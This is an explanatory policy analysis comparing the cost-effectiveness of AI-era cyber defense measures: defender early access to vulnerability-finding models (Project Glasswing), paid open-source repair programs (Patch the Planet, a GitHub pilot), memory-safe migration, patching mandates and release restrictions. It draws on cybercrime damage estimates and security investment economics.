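# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of measures that tilt AI cyber capability toward defense

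## What is being compared, and on what scale

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method or program for using one. For decades, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits took scarce human experts, but AI models now do both with little supervision. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes models such as Anthropic's Mythos that can find, attack and repair both zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers) and N-days (those already disclosed but not yet patched everywhere). These capabilities can help either side, since finding a flaw lets an attacker break in or a defender fix it.

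Governments, AI companies and charities have proposed or tried several ways to make AI cyber capability benefit defenders more than attackers. Under early access, an AI company gives chosen defenders a capable model before others can use it. Funders of open-source repair pay people to find and fix flaws in software whose code anyone may read and reuse, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Migration to memory-safe languages means rewriting C and C++ programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent a large class of flaws. Governments can also order organizations to shrink their attack surface, the systems and services that an attacker can reach, by installing patches to a deadline and disconnecting old devices. Finally, a company or government can impose a release restriction, which withholds, delays or limits a model to keep it from attackers but also keeps it from many defenders.

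A measure tilts AI capability toward defense if it lowers the expected harm from attacks by helping defenders more than it helps attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that scholars have also used "balance" to mean the likelihood that rivals attack each other, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that any single definition is feasible or desirable, and thinks the goal is to push toward defense wherever the balance now lies. For comparing measures, damage in dollars is the most practical meaning because one can add it up and divide it by what a measure costs. Relative spending would work poorly because published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Using dollars mostly leaves out coercion and quiet espionage, which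 often have no recorded financial cost.

The technology alone does not determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that decisions about research, development and deployment can shape the net advantage for each kind of tool. CSET, the Georgetown University center that published Lohn's work, says in its summary that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if AI reliably does the work that overwhelms defenders and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Whether they keep up depends on a sequence of routine tasks.

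### The chain from flaw to deployed fix

Finding and fixing a vulnerability takes five steps. A tool or a person finds a possible vulnerability, called a candidate finding. Someone confirms that it is real and that an attacker could use it. The finder reports it to the maintainer, the person who looks after an open-source project and decides which changes go in (a software company has staff for this). The maintainer writes or accepts a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, and publishes it. The owners of the machines at risk then install the patch, which makes it a deployed fix.

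Nobody is safer until the patch is installed, and some people may be worse off in the meantime. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves every machine without the patch open to an N-day attack.

The slowest step limits the whole chain. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 candidate findings a month, of which 300 are real, and the maintainers can repair 50. A better model that doubles the candidates to 2,000 leaves the number of patches at 50. The number may fall, since somebody has to sort through the extra thousand candidates.

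Patching seems to be falling behind the discovery of vulnerabilities. Surnow reports Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos within a month of its release. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of the telecom company Verizon's yearly breach study, reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year. That slowdown came before Mythos, since the study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on the growing backlog of patches than on AI help for attackers, though CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* adds that new models will probably make the problem worse. Meanwhile, attackers have sped up. Surnow puts the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its use as a weapon at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026.

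The five measures act at different points. Early access speeds up finding flaws. Repair money can pay for confirming, reporting and patching them, while orders to patch affect only deployment. A memory-safe rewrite prevents a class of flaws, so those flaws never need to be found or patched, though owners still have to install the new program. A release restriction slows attackers, in the hope that defenders finish first, but does not speed up the defenders' work. Each measure therefore depends on steps it does not improve, and a generous budget for one can achieve very little if a later step is delayed.

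### One formula for five measures

Harm averted is the expected harm without a measure minus the expected harm with it. For all five measures it can take the same form:

harm averted = H × s × f × T × (1 − m)

An invented example shows how it works. A foundation spends $20 million on repairing a file-transfer program that many hospitals use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
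| H | Expected annual harm: the sum, over possible attacks in a year, of probability times damage | $10 billion, for all hospitals |
| s | Share of H that passes through the route the measure touches | 2% |
| f | Fraction of that share the measure blocks | 30% |
| T | Years the effect lasts within the chosen horizon | 3 |
| m | Part that others would have averted anyway, or that attackers move elsewhere | 60% |

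Attacks through the program cost hospitals $200 million a year. The repairs block attacks that account for $60 million of that, or $180 million over three years. But 60% of this harm would have gone away anyway or is still inflicted by another route, so the repairs avert $72 million. Dividing by their $20 million cost gives $3.60 of harm averted per dollar.

If m is instead 95%, because the program's vendor was about to fix these flaws anyway, the same repairs return only 45 cents per dollar and the project loses money.

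Because the factors multiply, their errors multiply too. If each of the five could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be off by a factor of about twelve. If all five erred in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 243. Such estimates can distinguish a very good measure from a poor one, but not two decent measures from each other.

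H, however, is the same for all five measures. An error in H affects whether a measure appears worth its cost, but it doesn't change the ranking as long as everyone uses the same H. The ranking depends on s, f, T, m and the price.

Each of these terms is easy to get wrong. T starts when the measure takes effect, so with a five-year horizon, a rewrite that takes four years to reach users has a T of at most one. For a release restriction, f has to be a net figure, and could be negative, because the restriction also takes a tool away from defenders. Both f and m depend on rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone else has found. A repair averts harm only if an attacker would have found the flaw, and it deserves credit only if no other defender would have fixed it in time. The other half of m is the diversion of attacks, a long-standing concern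 in security economics. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) builds it into a standard model of how much firms should spend. The formula also treats measures one at a time. If two measures block the same attack, adding their totals counts that attack twice.

### How large is H?

The most careful recent estimate of global cybercrime damages comes from GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates and then made their own. They estimated that cybercrime causes about $200 billion a year in direct losses to individuals, another $200 billion in direct and response costs to businesses and institutions, and $100 billion in further spending on defense. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

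The interval is wide because the business part of the estimate depends on a guess about how much firms lose to incidents other than their worst. The authors began with a British government survey in which 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. That is about $726 per business surveyed. They tripled it to cover the year's other incidents, multiplied by 1.4 million British businesses, and scaled up to the whole British economy and then the world. They say plainly that the tripling is a guess. Counting only the worst incident would give roughly $60 billion, and treating all of the twenty or so attacks a year as equally bad would give about $1.2 trillion.

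The figure for individuals is just as sensitive. It rests on a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults, which found that six kinds of cybercrime cost the average adult $49 a year. To extend this to all cybercrime, the authors divide by the share that those six kinds make up. They use 30%, an older figure, although their table lists 14% for 2024. Dividing by 14% would raise the total for individuals to around $440 billion, but the grand total would still fall inside their interval.

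These figures cover direct losses, response costs and defense. They leave out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, distress, lost trust in digital systems and harm to national security. The authors think these omitted harms may well exceed the ones they counted. A survey of ordinary years also provides little evidence about rare disasters, such as a computer worm that destroys data as it spreads.

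Other published totals run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, largely because they measure different things. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. If the world loses in proportion to its economy, that implies global losses of about $70 billion if victims report nine losses in ten, or $631 billion if they report one in ten. The RAND Corporation published three models in 2018 with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Two of them don't include the probability of attack, so they measure what attackers could destroy if every attack succeeded, and one of those counts even cornfields as exposed. The third extends losses from about 900 unusually severe incidents to entire industries. Its result would be about 22% of the world's output, a loss too large to go unnoticed. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue,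 2025) reports a headline figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. NIST, the American standards agency, observes that most widely cited estimates lack technical details about how the data were collected or analyzed.

So $500 billion is a reasonable H, but software patches cannot reduce most of it. Of the $49 lost per American adult, $38 came from bank and credit card fraud. Some of that fraud uses data stolen in breaches, but much of it only requires fooling someone briefly. The total also includes defense spending, which does not automatically fall when an attack fails.

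The ways intruders get in give a rough first value for s. Exploitation of vulnerabilities opened 31% of breaches in Verizon's latest study, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports 32% among the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. These are shares of incidents, and expensive incidents may start differently from cheap ones. If the 31% share also holds for losses, exploitation accounts for about $62 billion of the $200 billion in business losses, or 12% of H. Applying the same share to individual losses too, which is surely too generous, raises the figure to 25%. These estimates cover all exploited software flaws, and any one measure would address only some of them.

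Nobody will be able to check the results against total cybercrime losses afterwards. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, and they conclude that the data are too poor to directly detect incremental changes due to AI. A measure that averts a few hundred million dollars in losses would have too small an effect to detect in the totals, so its benefit has to be calculated from estimates of s, f, T and m.

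### Why the Gordon–Loeb rule does not set public budgets

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a well-known economic answer to how much a firm should spend on protecting information. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, and L the potential loss multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. The expected loss is then vL. Spending on security reduces this loss, with diminishing returns, so the firm should keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar. For two broad families of returns, Gordon and Loeb proved that this optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL.

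One of the two families shows where the number comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes a constant fraction k of the remaining risk, so that the expected loss after spending z is vL·e^(−kz). The total of loss and spending is smallest at z = ln(kvL)/k. This optimal spending is a fraction ln(y)/y of vL, the expected loss with no spending, where y = kvL measures how productive security spending is. The fraction peaks at 1/e, when y equals e. It is lower when spending is less productive, because further spending soon stops being worthwhile, and when spending is more productive, because a small amount removes most of the risk. At y = 10, the firm should spend 23% of vL, which removes nine tenths of the risk.

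The rule has important limits. Gordon and Loeb assumed no fixed costs, excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, and did not model a single investment, such as a patch to a widely used open-source library, that protects many bodies of information with correlated risks. They also held the threat constant. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) shows that when a rational attacker responds to the defenses, a firm may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss.

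The bigger problem for public policy is that the firm counts only its own losses. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) separate the private cost of a breach from the cost to other organizations and individuals, and apply the rule to the sum. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $1 million, and its breaches would cost its customers and partners a further $4 million. The rule limits its spending to $370,000 if only its own loss counts, and to $1.84 million if the losses to others are included. The firm has no financial reason to spend the extra money unless someone pays or requires it to.

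Liability closes some of the gap, but unevenly. According to Surnow, American law typically holds the attacked company responsible. A 2017 data breach cost the credit firm Equifax $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575–700 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Software makers usually escape liability, as SolarWinds did after the 2020 attack that spread through its product. So the party that could fix a flaw most cheaply often has the least to lose from it, and a volunteer maintainer who fixes one gains almost nothing. Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks to fall on small and foreign firms, which cannot afford strong security and may not get access to the best models. A dollar total doesn't show how much these losses hurt small firms, because an amount that a bank can easily absorb can close a small business.

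Public spending therefore needs a different test from the firm's. It should be judged by how much harm an additional dollar prevents, no matter who would have suffered it, compared with how much harm that dollar would prevent elsewhere. Costs must be counted just as broadly, including grants and salaries, maintainers' unpaid hours, the staff time that every organization covered by an order to patch spends complying, and the useful work people can't do because a company or government has withheld a model.

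## Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing, April to November 2026

Differential access means shaping who can use an AI model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for the American government to adopt such a policy. Developers can restrict access more tightly for riskier models. If a model adds little to what attackers already have, the developer can promote access by publishing the model or helping defenders adopt it. For a riskier model, the developer can manage access by checking who the users are, deciding what each may do and watching for misuse. For the most dangerous models, the developer can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders whose work protects many other people.

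Even the strictest version makes those exceptions, because denial only delays attackers. They can steal a model, build their own, or wait until someone publishes a similar one. The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a similar one.

### Who got the model, and what Anthropic committed

Project Glasswing began with tightly restricted access. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and decided against a general release. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

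On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with a successor model, Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider program with three tiers of vetted access, so within six months it had gone from denying access by default to managing it.

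Anthropic did not expect the head start to last. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks. However, a rival's model ends the head start only once attackers can use it.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in cash donations. Its May and June updates do not give the amount of credit that partners used. The credits' face value also overstates their cost to Anthropic, which pays only for computing when a partner redeems them. Anthropic later set the model's price at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it reads and $125 per million that it writes. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation,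 which both fund open-source security, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) confirms that the company made these donations and announces a separate $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Under Glasswing, partners used the model on software they build or depend on, and Anthropic separately scanned open-source projects. Nearly all the public numbers are about Anthropic's scanning.

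Most of what is known about the partners comes from Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners found the 10,000 or more vulnerabilities that Surnow cites, all rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla tested the model and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders can see little of the other partners' fixes, because a company that repairs its own product does not have to say how it found the flaw.

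Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its coordinated vulnerability disclosures for open-source software. An Oracle engineer copied the May figures to a security mailing list a day after they appeared (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), so readers can still compare them with the current ones.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
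| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic gave reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and its policy gave maintainers 90 days. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the company was probably undercounting fixes. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

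Later figures weaken the argument that few bugs had been patched because the reports were recent. Everything reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of them were for bugs reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only about a quarter of those bugs. Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious bug presumably covers only bugs that had already been patched, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

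Findings are also piling up before they reach maintainers. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic, and by November they had confirmed 6,009 as valid. Only 1,862 reports had gone out by this route. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates or known bugs, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it lacks the capacity to report. Another 31,600 candidates had not gone through outside review. In June Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. At the pace since then, reporting every remaining candidate would take more than four years. Many candidates will not survive review, but the backlog has still grown.

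Anthropic also cautions that the patches it counts may not be widely installed. Some of the 629 are in programs that run on huge numbers of machines, such as the web server nginx and the encryption library OpenSSL, so the share of machines patched matters a great deal. The dashboard does not report that share.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which Garrity wrote a week after the November update, counts 217 fixes and calls this a staggering failure. He took the number from Anthropic's ledger, a list beside the dashboard that had 7,349 entries on 2 November, 217 of them with the status "fixed". Each entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint of one finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to see that nobody has altered them.

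The dashboard's 629 is a separate count of reported vulnerabilities for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines this count but doesn't define the ledger's "fixed", so the exact relation between the two has to be inferred. The most likely cause of the gap is delay in publication. Anthropic reveals the affected project only when the disclosure window closes, and until now its policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. A flaw that maintainers patched in October could therefore still be listed in the ledger as "disclosed".

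The waiting period cannot explain the whole gap, and the ledger also seems to be far behind events. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity recorded 421 patches on the September dashboard and 202 fixed entries in the ledger. By 2 November all of those patches were more than 45 days old, but the ledger had reached only 217. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and two weeks later acknowledged that it had not yet published some serious flaws whose 90 days were up.

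The better count of existing patches is therefore 629. Garrity reads the ledger as showing that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while maintainers fixed 15, but the dashboard count rose by 208 over the same period. His own tracker also supports the higher figure. It lists 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs) attributed to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes, though some may come from work outside the program.

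In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Garrity also misreads the 1,654 duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic discovered that many findings it had already reported were duplicates, so some maintainers had received the same bug more than once.

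His complaint about evidence is stronger. Outsiders cannot check most of the 629 flaws, because Anthropic has not revealed which they are. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same objection in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), where he found something "fishy" in the data and called the refusal to release details a big problem. Secrecy about an unpatched flaw protects its users, but that reason no longer applies once they have had time to install a patch.

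### What the 94.2% covers

Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real vulnerabilities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of all candidates. These are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious. The rate excludes the 3,225 reports that went straight to maintainers.

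The confirmed rate also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because the faulty code can't normally be reached or because the project never promised security against that kind of misuse. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The rate has risen from 91.4% in August, but the rise doesn't show that the model has become more accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and confirmed 4,576. By November, the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot produce more confirmations than reviews, so Anthropic must have reclassified some older findings or dropped some from the count. Either may be proper,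 for example if the company removed duplicates.

A real finding can also be much less serious than the model rated it. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

One maintainer who has received Mythos findings is Daniel Stenberg, who has maintained curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, for decades. An early scan gave him five findings, one of which proved to be a vulnerability. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to decide on nine. Depending on those nine, between 18% and 44% of the 34 will turn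 out to be vulnerabilities.

These numbers are compatible with the 94.2% rate. Curl's maintainers count only bugs that are vulnerabilities in curl, while the firms' rate also includes bugs that a project considers outside its security boundary. Many people have searched curl for flaws over many years, so the easy and serious ones are probably gone. The reports also reached curl without outside review. But maintainers have to judge every report, so curl's rate is the relevant one for estimating how much of their time the reports take.

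More maintainers will soon see unreviewed reports. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects at regular intervals and sends enrolled projects the model's reports immediately, with no person checking them first. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says Anthropic did this because its staff and contractors could not validate findings as fast as the models produced them. The service accepts established projects that matter to the security of many users. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

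That advice is sensible, because the scanner shifts the work of validation from firms that Anthropic pays to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Participation is optional, and a maintainer who knows the code may judge a report in minutes where an outsider needs a day. Well-staffed projects will probably benefit, but if a project has one overworked volunteer, reports would just wait in that person's queue instead of at Anthropic.

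### What a patch cost

Dividing the $100 million in credits by the 629 patches does not give a valid cost per patch, because the two numbers belong to different activities. The credits went to partners, whose fixes are mostly not public. The patches came largely from Anthropic's own scanning, whose cost is also not public.

Other defensible, or at least conceivable, choices give very different results. The last two rows of the table rest on invented assumptions about the partners.

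| What is counted | Cost | Fixes | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credits; the ledger's fixes | $100 million | 217 | $461,000 |
| All credits; only the 51% of patches that maintainers might rate serious | $100 million | 323 | $310,000 |
| All credits; the dashboard's patches | $100 million | 629 | $159,000 |
| The same, plus Mozilla's 271 fixes | $100 million | 900 | $111,000 |
| All credits; partners fixed 5,000 flaws of their own | $100 million | 5,629 | $18,000 |
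| A quarter of the credits used; the same fixes | $25 million | 5,629 | $4,400 |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest. Mozilla's example suggests the lower rows are more accurate for partners, who have paid staff and control their own code. But the table leaves out the wages of those staff, which may well exceed the value of the credits.

One can also roughly estimate the cost of the open-source effort alone. If an outside review costs $1,500, roughly a day of an expert's time, then 6,376 reviews cost $9.6 million, or about $15,000 for each patch so far. If maintainers spend $400 worth of time on each of 5,087 reports, that adds about $3,000 per patch. These estimates exclude computing costs. Most of the confirmed flaws have no patch yet, so the cost per patch should fall if the backlog clears. With 3,000 patches, the same reviews would cost about $3,200 per patch.

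None of these figures accounts for rediscovery, which has the opposite effect. If others would have fixed 60% of the flaws in time anyway, each additional fix costs two and a half times as much as each patch. Rediscovery seems to be becoming more common. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in one case the security company AISLE supplied a fix for OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic also says it sees more rediscovery as models improve.

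Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that secrecy has little value if attackers with similar models will find the flaw anyway. But at the start of November, maintainers had patched one reported flaw in eight. If Anthropic publishes an unpatched flaw, it gives attackers a description they might not otherwise have had, and early access then adds to expected harm. Anthropic lowers that risk by sending a proposed patch where it can and by allowing more time for software that is hard to update. It also exempts findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

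Whether the money was well spent depends on how many attacks it prevented, and the evidence on that is the thinnest. Of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Garrity concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers learned of them. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group of similar flaws that nobody fixed early.

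The credits and donations total at most $104 million. If exploited vulnerabilities cost businesses about $62 billion a year, as the rough estimate from Verizon's breach share implies, Glasswing would break even by averting about one six-hundredth of a single year's losses. That seems a low threshold for a program that reached the makers of the main operating systems and browsers, although partners' staff costs would raise it. No published data show that Glasswing has met it, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

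### Are frontier models too expensive for defense?

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt object that programs like Glasswing concentrate on the most capable and most expensive models. They write that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital group or a water utility with thousands of systems to watch could not afford it. They compare heavy reliance on such models to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, defenders gain nothing from the extra expense.

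Mozilla's results are the best public evidence against Schneier. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, also reported that Mythos was unusually precise for the amount of text it processed. Mozilla's comparison is still weaker evidence than a controlled test, because it involved two different versions of Firefox and Mozilla may have searched the later one harder. Opus 4.6 was also a leading model when it came out, so the comparison provides little evidence about small models.

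One reply to the IAPS objection is that computing is only part of the cost of finding a flaw, because a person still has to check each candidate. In an invented example, a small model costs $20 per candidate and is right 30% of the time, while a frontier model costs $500 per candidate and is right 90% of the time. If checking a candidate costs $1,000, each real flaw costs $3,400 with the small model and about $1,700 with the frontier model, because reviewers spend less time on false candidates. If better tools cut the cost of checking to $100, the small model becomes cheaper, at $400 per real flaw compared with $667 for the frontier model.

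So the answer depends on how much checking costs, how far the models differ in precision, and what the task is. A flaw in a widely used library has to be found only once, and the patch can protect everyone who installs it, so a high price per search is easy to justify. But each utility has to monitor its own network for intruders continuously, which makes a price 25 times higher a serious obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt are mainly concerned with this broader kind of automation, and their objection still holds for it.

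Some evidence also suggests that defenders can do a great deal without the restricted model. In the spring Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The flaws that customers patched may have been less serious, and Anthropic attributes much of the speed to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteer maintainers.

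## Money for open-source repair: Patch the Planet and the estimates behind such funds

Many open-source projects have no paid staff to repair their code. Gascón writes in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript, the language behind most interactive websites. He and his colleagues at the OpenJS Foundation, which registers flaws in JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks in September and October, partly to show other volunteers that taking a break is acceptable.

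Shared code is underfunded because everyone who uses it benefits from a repair, whether or not they paid. Suppose 10,000 firms use a library, and a $100,000 repair would save each of them $50. The repair is worth $500,000, yet no single firm has a reason to pay for it. Attackers don't have this problem. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage for the Institute for Progress, points out that one ransomware attack can earn the attackers millions, while the gains from better security are spread over many users, each of whom counts on someone else to find the bugs.

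Past funding for open-source security was small given how many people use the software. In 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation drew up a ten-part plan that needed more than $150 million, according to Barracuda's *Open source software security may soon improve* (2022). Brundage puts the historical funding of Alpha-Omega, one of the funds that received Anthropic's donations, in the low millions.

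AI has since increased the work. Popular projects used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and some now get hundreds at once, the foundation's technology chief says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that the OpenSSL team went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. He also counts at least five industry coalitions that formed within two months to help. The one with the largest budget he mentions, a $5 billion effort by IBM and Red Hat, concentrates on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use, so libraries those customers don't use may still get nothing.

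Alpha-Omega argues that funders can improve security by paying people for work they already do unpaid. Several programs in 2026 tried something similar, but they mostly paid outside experts to help maintainers rather than paying the maintainers.

### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 with the security company Trail of Bits, which committed its whole research organization to the first phase. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how a finding becomes a merged patch, meaning one that the maintainers have accepted into the project's code.

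The engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want, such as checking reports, writing patches or improving automated tests. They then search the code with OpenAI's models. For each candidate finding, an engineer reproduces the evidence, checks whether the flaw involves an attack that the project promises to withstand, removes duplicates and reassesses the severity. The engineer also writes and tests a patch. The maintainers decide whether to merge it and how to disclose the flaw.

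In Patch the Planet, paid engineers rather than maintainers check the reports and write the patches. The maintainers still have to read every patch, because a bad one could break the program or introduce a new flaw. Anthropic's OSS Scanner takes nearly the opposite approach, sending unreviewed reports to projects that volunteer for them.

By the launch, Trail of Bits had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and had dozens of patches merged. Its engineers also left tools that projects can keep using. One is a laboratory for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. The engineers built it in less than a day with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and estimate that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand. Another tool takes published flaws and searches other code for similar ones. If maintainers keep running such tools, the benefit will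 last longer than that of a single patch, but it is doubtful that a project with one overworked volunteer would keep running them.

Trail of Bits later listed 2,036 potential bugs from 70 codebases on its public tracker. Of these, 213 had a proposed fix waiting, and maintainers had merged fixes for another 466 (23%). That merged share is about twice what Glasswing's dashboard shows for Anthropic's reports, but the two are hard to compare because the tracker includes reports that were later closed as invalid, and its "potential bugs" need not be vulnerabilities.

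The entries also differ greatly in importance, which a count of merged fixes doesn't reflect. Many concern scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network packets, and dozens of these describe a malformed packet that makes scapy stop recording traffic. That could matter to someone who relies on scapy to monitor a network, but it seems unlikely to lead to many ransomware attacks. Other entries concern the checking of digital signatures or the theft of private keys, where a single flaw could do more damage than all the interrupted recordings combined.

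OpenAI's announcement gives no budget. If 30 engineers who each cost $300,000 a year worked on the project for five months, their time would cost $3.75 million, or about $8,000 per merged fix. Those staffing numbers are invented, and the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tested a similar approach on a smaller scale. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to GitHub staff in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

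According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem and proposed a fix. Manual checks took them an average of about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. Only 14 of those fixes had reached an official release, so people who install official releases did not yet have the other 41.

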